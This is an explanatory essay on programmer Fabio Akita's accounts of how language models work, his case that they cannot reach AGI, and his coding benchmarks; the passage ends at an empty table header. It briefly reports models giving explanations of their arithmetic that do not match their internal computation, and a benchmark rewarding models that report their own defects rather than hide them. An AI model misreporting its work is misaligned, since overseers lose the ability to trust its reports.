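# Fabio Akita on how language models work, AGI claims and the AI boom

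## Who is Fabio Akita, and how do the videos explain language models?

Fabio Akita is a Brazilian programmer and company founder who has written about computing online since 2006, mostly in Portuguese. Since 2023, much of that work has dealt with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Akita uses LLMs every day and recommends them, but also calls them "glorified text generators" and argues that their design cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Many listeners find this contradictory, and Akita has put a lot of effort into denying that it is.

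Akita's first audience came from Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications in the programming language Ruby. The show notes of Top End Devs' *285 RR Ruby Conf Brazil and Building Communities with Fabio Akita* credit Akita with the first Portuguese book on Rails, though Akita calls it only "one of the first". Costa (2010), who met Akita at an American conference, described Akita in *RailsConf 2010* as a well-known speaker and evangelist who interviewed other Rails people at every event. RubyEvents lists Akita as organizer of RubyConf Brasil from 2008 to 2016. In 2011, Akita co-founded Codeminer 42, a software outsourcing company.

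The YouTube channel, Akitando, came later. Akita has given 2018 as its starting year, though the blog's About page links the start to Covid-19. The 2018 date fits better because the blog's archive lists episode 84 under September 2020. Akita reports on the About page that the channel passed 500,000 subscribers in mid-2025, more than a year after the last videos. After the channel ended, Akita kept explaining the same ideas in interviews on the podcasts Flow and Inteligência Ltda., sometimes for hours, and on the blog, which now has English versions of many posts. In October 2026 Akita turned that year's 131 posts into a free book, *Competent Enough*.

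### Akitando #142

Akita's main video on how LLMs work is episode 142, *Entendendo COMO ChatGPT Funciona* ("Understanding HOW ChatGPT Works"), posted on 19 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's launch.

One part concerns the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. Akita compares it with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's own phrases into questions. Akita recalls the video in the English version of *RANT* (2026) and writes that ELIZA passed the test "without needing AI at all". That overstates ELIZA's performance. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version in which judges talked for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side.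 Judges took ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4.5, when instructed to play a human character, 73 percent of the time. ELIZA's result supports Akita's wider point that people see minds where there are none, but the gap between the two programs is a reason not to treat ELIZA and an LLM as the same trick.

Akita summarizes the core of the episode as how transformers generate text using probabilities, within limits of context, cost and scale. The transformer, published in 2017, is the neural network design behind today's main LLMs.

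To generate text, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. The model turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and uses the matches to weight an average of their values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the answer or when it reaches the length limit.

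A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. If candidate i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 (invented numbers, not Akita's). At temperature 1 they get about 66, 24 and 10 percent. At temperature 0.5 they get about 86, 12 and 2 percent, and their order stays the same, as it does at any temperature. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable, but not more correct. If the model scores a wrong token highest, a low temperature makes it pick that token more reliably.

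The second half of the episode's title is "Rodando sua Própria IA" ("Running Your Own AI"), and Akita did so with Vicuna 30B, a chatbot with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Vicuna is an open-weight model, so anyone can download those parameters. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna*, its makers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model, or trained it further, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They also raised its maximum context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, to 2,048 tokens. That is about 200 lines of code at ten tokens per line, a rule of thumb that Akita later gave. Thirty billion parameters at 16 bits each take 60 gigabytes of memory, and the best consumer graphics cards of 2023 had 24. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the total to about 15. Akita concluded at the time that such models could help programmers but not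 replace them, and that they were not AGI.

### Teaching by building

In April 2025 Akita went from describing the loop to publishing code that runs it. Akita (2025), in *LLM Hello World*, presents Tiny Qwen CLI, a teaching program that runs a Qwen 2.5 Coder model on a single consumer graphics card. (The text gives the model 70 billion parameters, but the program's configuration loads the version with 14 billion.)

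The best part of the lesson shows how such a model "reads" a file. The instructions at the top of each session list a few commands in capital letters, including one for loading a file and one for fetching a web page. When the model's output contains the file-loading command, an ordinary Python script spots it by pattern matching, opens the file, pastes the contents into the chat history and sends a message asking the model to continue. The model only produces text, and the script acts on it. Coding agents, which put an LLM in a loop of reading files, running commands and correcting code, work on the same principle with many more tools, so following Akita's forty-odd lines of Python makes them much easier to understand.

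Akita also stresses that the model's files are read-only. Nothing a user types changes the parameters, and Tiny Qwen discards the history when the session ends. This is true of a running model. But Akita also says that no ChatGPT or Gemini "will ever know anything about what you said", because most chats are garbage as training material. Vicuna is a counterexample, since it was made by training LLaMA on chats. A company that keeps its users' conversations can select the good ones and train its next model on them.

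The post is weakest on long contexts. Akita writes that a model with a million-token context cannot attend to all of it, and so slides its attention to whichever part seems most relevant to the question. Sliding-window attention actually limits each token to a fixed number of tokens just before it, whether or not they are relevant, and many models use it in only some layers or not at all. Akita presents "scaled dot-product attention" as a way of doing sliding windows, but it is the standard attention formula given above. Akita is still right to warn that a model follows its opening instructions less reliably as a chat grows longer.

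In May 2025 Akita tried to change a model's parameters. Zig is a young programming language whose syntax changes with each version, and version 0.14 was too recent for the models available then. Qwen3-8B gave the current version as 0.11 or 0.12, ChatGPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 gave 0.11, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 0.10. Pasting in the manual was a poor remedy because every new session would have to load it again, and Akita (2025) calculates in *Teaching the Latest Zig to Your LLM* that it came to about 50,000 tokens.

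Akita chose LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shared dimension of B and A is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Akita trained Qwen3-8B on almost 900 kilobytes of release notes, documentation and sample code, plus a few hand-written questions and answers that the script repeated to give them more weight. After more than an hour of training, the model generated text claiming to know Zig 0.14, but it still produced made-up details and faulty code. Akita called the result a semi-success.

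For the second try, described in *Final Attempt to Train an LLM with LoRA*, Akita (2025) used bigger hardware. He rented an H100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, for $3 an hour and trained Qwen3-32B for nearly six hours. Memory was so tight that the finished model would start only with a context of 10,000 tokens. Part of the memory goes to the "KV cache", stored results that save the model from recomputing the whole text for every new token. The model explained one new Zig feature better than the smaller one had. But each time Akita asked for a simple chat program, it generated tokens until it ran out of room, without producing usable code.

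Akita guessed that the training texts were too long and had no markers to show where an answer ends, so the model lost its tendency to stop. Another possible cause is that the script Akita published reads the manuals with a loader that by default treats each line of a file as a separate example, so the model may have trained on thousands of disconnected lines instead of long texts. It is also hard to say whether the LoRA caused the failure, because Akita ran the unmodified Qwen3-32B only to time its loading and never gave it the same request under the same 10,000-token limit. Akita was open about being new to training and asked researchers for help. The episode is good evidence that fine-tuning is difficult for a skilled programmer working alone, but it provides very little evidence about what LLMs can learn.

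In October 2026 Akita trained a model from scratch in *I Trained My Own AI Model*. He started with microgpt, 200 lines of Python by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and added a tokenizer, a first round of training on plain text, a second on instructions, and a server to run the model. Processing 10 billion tokens on one home graphics card took 137 hours and cost at most about 80 reais in electricity. The model has 337 million parameters. It gets 58 of 100 simple Python functions right and scores zero on any task that requires acting in a repository, a project's full collection of files.

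Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, quotes Karpathy's figure of 300 billion training tokens for each model in OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 family. One of the small ones, Ada, had 350 million parameters, so Akita's model is about the size of Ada and was trained on a thirtieth of the data. It shows as well as any video could that an LLM contains no magic. But the same loop also runs in the commercial models that Akita, in the same month, judged competent enough to automate real software engineering, so the loop doesn't explain the difference between them.

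### What "text generator" leaves out

Akita is fairly careful about the two labels. The English version of Akita's February 2026 post defines a text generator as a program that uses probability to work out the likeliest next token from the text so far. "Glorified" refers to how people treat the program, which Akita compares to how the apes in *2001: A Space Odyssey* treat the monolith. Akita defines a "stochastic parrot" as something that repeats material by a partly random method. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who used it in a stronger sense, for a system that stitches together word sequences without any reference to meaning. Akita's definition leaves out the part about meaning and keeps the randomness, which is less important. The first code sample in *LLM Hello World* turns off random sampling, and the model still writes its sorting function.

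"Text generator" correctly describes how a model produces output. It explains why the same question can get different answers and why a model needs outside programs to open a file. It doesn't explain how the model arrives at its scores. Akita presents Markov chains and transformers as the simple and complicated ways of guessing the next word. A simple Markov chain looks up how often each word followed the last few. A transformer could in principle be doing that on a huge scale, or it could be working something out, and either way it would produce one token at a time. A chess program also produces one move at a time, even though it considers many moves before choosing each one.

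Interpretability researchers have begun to examine what happens inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku led to which outputs, then altered the features to check. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before writing the next line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

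These results are hard to reconcile with Akita's claim, in the English version of the first Zig post, that an LLM holds "millions of PRE-PROGRAMMED ANSWERS". If the answer about Dallas were stored, swapping an intermediate step would not change it to Sacramento. Another result in the same paper fits Akita's view better. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation was plausible text that did not match the calculation. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works through a simplified stand-in for the model. The evidence therefore shows some multi-step computation and some planning ahead in particular cases, but not how much of an LLM's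 behavior works that way.

The other omission concerns training. In the first stage, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. "Predicts the next word" describes that stage exactly. For the later stage, Akita pictures hundreds of people writing the questions and answers that a company wants its model to reproduce. This does happen, but since late 2024 developers have relied more and more on reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole solution with no text to copy, a program checks it, for instance by comparing a final number or running tests, and the update makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had only had the first stage, rewarding correct answers and a set layout. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics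 competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its solutions grew much longer during training.

Akita writes that every LLM has worked "exactly like this" since 2022, which is true of the loop. But after reinforcement learning, the probabilities also reflect which continuations earned a reward, so they are no longer an estimate of what a human author would have written next. A model can get better at earning rewards without getting better at imitating its training text.

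## Does Akita's case that language models cannot become AGI hold up?

Akita's position on AGI is narrower than the podcast clips suggest. In *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon*, Akita (2025) argues that nobody can reach AGI with the current LLM architecture, which the post's English version calls "a certainty". He says AGI will require a discovery nobody has made yet, which could come in 2 years or in 20.

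So Akita does not think that AGI is impossible or that LLMs are useless. In his February 2026 post on whether AI killed programmers, he recommends LLMs for exploring old code, adding tests and translating screens, and denies ever having been an AI "hater".

Akita also argues that the burden of proof falls on the companies selling AGI, because nobody can prove a negative. That is a fair reply to a chief executive who claims AGI without evidence, but it doesn't make Akita's own conclusion "a certainty". Computer scientists routinely prove negatives, and Akita himself appeals to a DeepMind theorem and to undecidability. He also points to slowing progress and the limits of training data.

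### The S-curve

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens toward a ceiling. The usual formula is L/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))), where L is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. In the February post, Akita fits the GPT models to such a curve. In his account, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was gigantic, the step to GPT-4 was smaller, and most ordinary people barely noticed GPT-5. Each generation also needed more hardware and energy, and the supply of training data ran out. Developers turned to synthetic data, which Akita expects to give diminishing returns, and sites such as Stack Overflow are getting less new material because programmers now put their questions to LLMs. By September, in *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), Akita was betting that models had been at the ceiling for a while, "probably since Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model from February.

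The ceiling of an S-curve is very hard to estimate from its early part. Well before the midpoint t₀, the curve is almost exactly L·e^(k(t−t₀)), where L is the ceiling, and doubling L while moving t₀ later by (ln 2)/k leaves that expression unchanged. To estimate the ceiling, someone has to see the curve start to bend. Akita thinks he sees this, but ordinary users' impressions are weak evidence for it. If GPT-4 already answered most of their questions, they had little chance to notice a better model. Benchmarks have a similar problem, since a score out of 100 has to flatten near 100 even if models keep improving. Akita has rebuilt his own coding benchmark from scratch three times.

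A test on which models scored near zero at the time of the supposed ceiling is more informative. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test launched in March, humans could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup in November. Developers may well have trained on similar games, so the jump could overstate how general the improvement is, but it still counts against a plateau.

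The pace of progress supports the same conclusion. Improvement slows past the midpoint of an S-curve. But METR (2026), an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research.

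Akita's cost argument holds up somewhat better. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. This contradicts the idea that each better model needs a much bigger training run. Akita is right, though, that developers have advanced largely by optimizing, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But Akita is wrong to infer from this optimization that a ceiling is near, because developers keep changing their methods, even though any fixed method may well have a ceiling.

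The data argument leaves out reinforcement learning, which lets developers keep training after they run out of human text, as long as they can check the model's answers. *A Bear Case*, another skeptic's forecast, predicts that reinforcement learning will make LLMs reliable tools but will not generalize much beyond domains where answers are easy to check. This is a better skeptical argument than the S-curve because it is consistent with the gains on ARC-AGI-3 and on METR's well-specified tasks, and similar gains on work that is hard to check would refute it.

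### Recombination and the Navier–Stokes proof

Akita next argues that LLMs can only redo what people have already done. The English version of the February post says that everything they know how to do "either already exists or already existed". Anthropic had recently announced that Claude had built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Akita was unimpressed because students write C compilers and Claude had the existing compiler GCC to compare against. On this view, an LLM might produce another social network, but it could not have come up with the idea before social networks existed. Akita also said LLMs would not contribute to "cutting-edge research and new discoveries".

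Seven months later, OpenAI's agents settled a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when f is zero, either in unbounded space or in a repeating box. The other two say that, in those same settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI proved breakdown with a force. Akita points out that the more famous question, whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, is still open. He also reports that on 11 September Clay described the prize problem as having "apparently been settled".

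Akita replies that OpenAI used brute force. By his account, about 10,000 agents ran in parallel for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, and *New Scientist* estimated the cost at about $15 million at list prices. Akita concludes that a huge amount of computing power can complete the last steps of some problems, but that this differs from opening up new mathematics.

The token counts are far too small for "brute force" in the literal sense of trying every possibility. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of just three tokens, and 130 billion tokens would not be enough to write out one in ten thousand of them. The number of possible texts as long as a long proof is vastly larger. The agents, at about 13 million tokens each, could only have succeeded if the models were good at choosing which lines to pursue and recognizing one that worked. The search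 was enormous and expensive, but its scale doesn't explain how the models made those choices. Calling the process a search also doesn't show that the answer was in the training data.

A more serious objection is that the proof's central idea may have come from the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge, who had been working on the problem for months by an unusual route. According to Akita, who relies on press interviews, Buckmaster said that OpenAI's proof took the same route and asked whether the model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI says it never saw their work. If the idea did come from them, the agents deserve much less credit for this proof.

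But Navier–Stokes is no longer the only case. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The disproof constructs "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Mathematicians did not know whether such spheres existed, so a model could hardly have retrieved one.

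Whether this refutes Akita depends on what "recombination" means. His claim is false if it means that an LLM never produces a true and important result that was missing from its training data. If it means that an LLM assembles known symbols and techniques in a new order, the claim is true, but the same is true of most human proofs, so it doesn't establish a limit on LLMs. Akita's example of the social network suggests a meaning between these two, that LLMs don't originate the concepts that open a new field. The proofs don't show whether that is true. Akita also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI increasingly delivers answers without the understanding that human work on a problem produces. That is a serious worry about mathematics as a profession, but a proof can be new even if nobody learns much from it.

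### The DeepMind theorem

In the English version of the 2025 post, Akita writes that DeepMind has "already proven it mathematically", meaning that LLMs cannot reach AGI, but names no paper. The two most likely candidates are by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Tom Everitt, fits Akita's mention of a "causal model". *General agents contain world models* (2025) fits the date, since it came out about two weeks before Akita's post.

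Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes decisions in an environment where some variables cause others, and that must adapt when someone changes those variables. The agent's regret is the gap between how well it does and how well it could have done. They prove that if its regret stays low across a large enough set of such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. As the regret goes to zero, the model becomes exact.

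The 2025 paper replaces the interference with a requirement that the agent succeed at long goals. To find out how likely an action is to open a door, an experimenter can tell the agent to try it 100 times and let it choose whether to win by having the door open at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so if its choice flips at around k = 30, the chance of the door opening is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers a predictive model of the whole environment, and the estimates get more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. Any agent that is good enough at enough goals must have learned such a model, even if nobody built one into it.

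Both theorems apply to agents of any design, including transformers, and show that general competence requires a world model. To reach Akita's conclusion from there, one would also have to show that an LLM cannot learn a world model, and neither paper does that. The theorems could even support the opposite view, because an LLM agent that proved competent across a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its training objective.

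Akita adds his own claim that having a causal model of all problems would mean already knowing the answer to every question. This confuses a model with a list of answers. People can use a model to work out answers they don't yet have, just as they can use a good road map to plan a route that nobody has driven.

Researchers have proved real limits on transformers, but these don't prove Akita's case either. A transformer does a fixed amount of layered computation before each token, and some problems probably can't be solved in one such pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if transformers can write intermediate steps, and the number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the input, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. This doesn't guarantee that training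 will find the right parameters, but it means the architecture alone is not the obstacle.

### Undecidability and bug-free code

Akita's other mathematical argument concerns bugs. No equation can take in any program and guarantee that it has none, Akita writes, and waiting for better technology won't change that. The result behind this goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do it. Then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Now run D on itself. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. So H is wrong. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. (Akita's explanation, that programming languages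 are "not deterministic", is mistaken, since every step of this argument works for deterministic programs.)

The theorem rules out a single method that gives a correct answer for every program. A checker that sometimes returns no answer is still possible, and so is a proof about a particular program. The limit also applies to any fixed procedure a human reviewer might follow, and nobody has shown that humans can do better. Undecidability therefore can't explain why an LLM's code needs a senior programmer to check it, though there are good practical reasons for that check.

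Akita also applies undecidability to the question of which discovery will lead to AGI, which makes no sense because only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For any single question with a definite answer, some program prints that answer, and the hard part is finding out which program does.

A particular program can be proved correct. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of C. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009. Akita also cites seL4, in the appendix to the September post, but objects that almost nobody will pay for such a proof on a large system.

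That objection is about how much human work proofs require, and AI has been changing that. In an October 2026 post on formal proofs, Akita reports that Anthropic proved that 123 open-source libraries never crash, using 180 million lines of AI-written proof. That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. At the seL4 team's pace, it would have taken people 18,000 years of work, although AI-written proofs may be wordier. zkSecurity describes a smaller case in which AI agents write programs in assembly, a language close to machine code, and prove them correct in Lean. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make this kind of verification mainstream. An LLM's use of probabilities matters much less here, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof however the model arrived at it.

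Deciding what to prove remains hard. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, identifies hallucination and the difficulty of specifying goals as the two big obstacles to vibe coding. Some requirements are hard even to express in code. Cryptographic programs must take the same time on every input, because an attacker can otherwise learn secrets by timing them, but Trail of Bits notes in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that most programming languages give programmers no way to require this. Akita's demand for an experienced human makes much more sense as a point about specifications than as a consequence of Turing's theorem.

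### From "cannot" to "competent enough"

By October 2026 Akita was making a different argument. In "LLMs + Agents = competent enough", Akita says that LLMs have converged near the transformer's ceiling and that the leap everyone felt in 2025 and 2026 came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs the agent loop. Akita considers the combination already good enough to automate real software engineering. Two months earlier, in *Hot Take* (2026), Akita had dismissed "harness engineering" as a label for selling courses and consulting hours. The two posts are compatible, because one can value the software and still dismiss the label.

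The harness clearly matters. When Akita ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code's harness instead of OpenCode's, its score on his coding benchmark rose from 69 to 89. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But the rise from under 1 percent to 79 happened on the standard setup, so a better harness can't account for it. Akita also connected his homemade model to OpenCode, and it still failed every repository task, because a harness helps only if the model has learned to use it.

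Akita may well be right that models are "competent enough" even if he is wrong that they have reached a ceiling. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) makes a related case with an analogy to aircraft speed, and points to reports that recent open-weight models are already useful coding agents when people harness them well. Airliners stopped getting faster decades ago, although engineers knew how to build faster planes. Similarly, programmers might stop needing better models while the models go on improving. Akita tends to treat the lack of need for better models as evidence that models have stopped improving.

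The September post "The Limits of LLMs" moves further from the original claim. In its subtitle, Akita calls LLMs good at reproducing what exists and expensive for what doesn't. He notes that 81.5 percent of GitHub activity takes place in private repositories, which training on public code can't reach. In his own projects with old game consoles, the models stalled and fell into "directed brute force" when they had neither an existing program to follow nor an "oracle", a way to check whether the output is right. This argument is much better than the one about recombination because it comes from direct experience, agrees with *A Bear Case*, and explains why AI has done so well in mathematics, where a proof checker can serve as the oracle. But saying that new work is expensive for LLMs is a weaker claim than saying they cannot do it, and costs can fall.

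The 2025 thesis is harder to test because Akita never says what would count as a new discovery. The February post classes reasoning models and teams of agents as optimizations of the same architecture, but that architecture is not entirely fixed. Epoch AI found that response times grow with prompt length along clearly different curves for GPT and Claude models, and it notes that many open models have moved from standard attention to more efficient designs. If a company builds AGI in 2029 from a transformer with modified attention and a new training method, Akita could say that the training method was the missing discovery. If no company does, the current architecture will have failed as he predicted.

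Akita could fix this by saying in advance which changes count, such as replacing the transformer. His thesis could then be tested against his definition of AGI, which requires a system to reason, decide and evolve autonomously. An LLM agent that kept learning from its own work for months, using existing training methods and with no human choosing its lessons, would be strong evidence against the thesis. So would an agent that cheaply ported an unfamiliar console game without a reference or emulator to check against, or one that introduced a concept that human researchers built a new field around.

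## What do Akita's coding tests show, and what do they imply for programmers' jobs?

Akita's opinion of LLMs as programming tools has changed much more than his opinion of AGI. In May 2025 he asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a Zig program using llama.cpp, a library for running LLMs on ordinary computers. It failed, and Akita blamed the newness of the language and the library. That month he also compared LLMs to loot boxes, video-game prizes that players buy without knowing what is inside, and complained that the industry's incentives all push programmers to use more tokens. He wrote that vibe coding, or building software by instructing an AI and hardly reading the code, does not work.

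In January 2026 he went back to Zig and llama.cpp with Claude Opus 4.5 and a coding agent called Crush. This time the model updated the outdated library calls in a chat program, fixed a crash and got the program working for nearly $8. Both the model and the agent had changed since May, so it's hard to say which change led to the better result.

### Agile Vibe Coding

The next month Akita used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a newsletter with a podcast, blog and Discord bot. The work took 274 commits (saved, labeled changes to the code) over 8 days. He calls the method "Agile Vibe Coding" and describes it as ordinary software engineering applied to AI.

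The programmer asks for one change small enough to check. The agent writes the code and its tests, runs them and corrects what fails. The programmer then reviews the result, asks for adjustments and commits it before starting the next change. Akita tells people to avoid instructions like "fix everything in this legacy system". Small steps suit an LLM because it needs only the relevant code in its context. They also let the programmer go back to the last commit if something breaks.

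In *Software Is Never 'Done'* (2026), Akita reports that the newsletter he had declared finished at 1,323 tests gained 61 commits and 99 tests over the next ten days. He counted 125 such commits across four projects, one of which he had built in a day and had to fix when real users arrived. He takes this as evidence against the idea that one good prompt can produce a finished system.

In March, Akita spent days building a detector for speech bubbles in manga with OpenCV, a toolkit of hand-designed image-processing methods. He then threw it out and rebuilt it in hours around an existing neural network trained for the purpose. He lost those days because he chose the wrong approach, and faster coding did not prevent that mistake.

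By April, Akita reported that he had spent more than 500 hours using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and had generated 400,000 lines of code. This is strong evidence that an experienced programmer can ship a lot of working software with these tools, but weak evidence of how much faster they made him. Nobody built the same projects without AI for comparison, and splitting work into small commits raises the number of commits.

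### A benchmark that keeps changing

Akita also runs a benchmark that gives each model the same programming job. In the first version, the model had to build a chat application in Rails with RubyLLM, a library for calling LLMs from Ruby. At first, Akita gave too much weight to correct RubyLLM calls, so incomplete projects scored too well. In *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026), he divided the score among eight criteria, including completeness (25 percent), RubyLLM (20 percent) and tests (15 percent), and audited 24 models again.

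The audits are the most useful part of Akita's tests. In July, Grok 4.5 produced an application that passed its own tests. But the program added each new message to the chat history and then sent it again, so the LLM received it twice. The test missed the bug because it built the history without the new message, which never happens in real use. Akita writes in *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) that only a user would have run into the bug.

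The scores are much less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58 out of 100 at the start of July because, as Akita explains in *LLM Benchmark* (2026), its application would have crashed on the first real chat request. The same model scored 95 at the end of the month, after Akita had changed the prompt, the requirements, the scoring and the harness. GPT 5.6 Sol's score fell from 92 to 85 when he audited the same work again.

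In *New LLM Benchmark I Reran Every Test* (2026), Akita says that a score measures the model together with its harness, prompt, tools and audit, and that differences of one or two points among the leaders are noise. This second version of his benchmark was harder because models had to make the application survive a restart and run across two server processes, then grade their own work against 14 goals. Honest grading was worth 15 points, so a model gained more by reporting a defect than by hiding it.

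The current version, v4, dates from September. Akita planted real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in a Rails application and ranked 39 models by vigilance instead of completeness. This cost more than $4,000 in nine days. Vigilance is better to measure because a programmer can easily spot a missing feature but may not see a security hole. Six models tied for first place. The table gives some of the scores Akita has published since.

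| Model | Where it ran | v4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Company's servers | 97.0 |
| Genesys PI House (LUA Vision, Brazil) | Company's servers | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Four rented B300 processors | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | One rented B300 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | Home PC with an RTX 5090 | 91.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Home PC with a Strix Halo chip | 80.0 |

The last four are open-weight models. The B300 is a data-center processor with 288 gigabytes of memory, while the RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card with 32. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, as Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Even the compressed copies he tried took up more than 70 gigabytes. Akita ran the model with Strata, a program that keeps the most-used parts of the model on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's main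 memory.

In a later post, Akita reports that a compressed version of the same model, called Q2_0, scored 100 in all six "hard runs" on an RTX 5090. This score probably comes from a different test. Akita labels the 91 as a v4 score but not the 100, and if both were on the v4 scale, a compressed model on a home PC would have beaten Muse Wonder. The setup had also changed, since Strata produced 159 tokens per second in the first case and 259 in the second. The two scores therefore don't establish a nine-point improvement.

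Home hardware has still improved quickly. In July Akita wrote that local models were not worth using for programming, but by October he considered this one almost good enough to replace the cloud, although 159 tokens per second was too slow for his own work. Some models do worse at home, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 86 in the cloud and 44.5 at home. Renting a B300 rarely makes sense for one person, since it costs $218 a day, while a benchmark run through the same model's cloud service costs about a dollar.

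### A second opinion on Rails

All of these scores depend on one person's choice of task and one person's audit, often of very few runs. The Rails Foundation, which supports the development of Rails, commissioned a separate test from the consultancy Evil Martians to measure how well coding agents work on Rails code (*Agents on Rails*, 2026). Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that 12 models succeeded on small tasks between 65 and 92 percent of the time.

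The second stage was much harder. Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave agents 20 feature requests for Fizzy, a real project-management application, worded as a product manager would write them. At maximum reasoning effort, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 53 percent of the time. Four of the models tested also appear in Akita's July ranking.

| Model | Akita, July (out of 100) | Fizzy requests completed, maximum effort |
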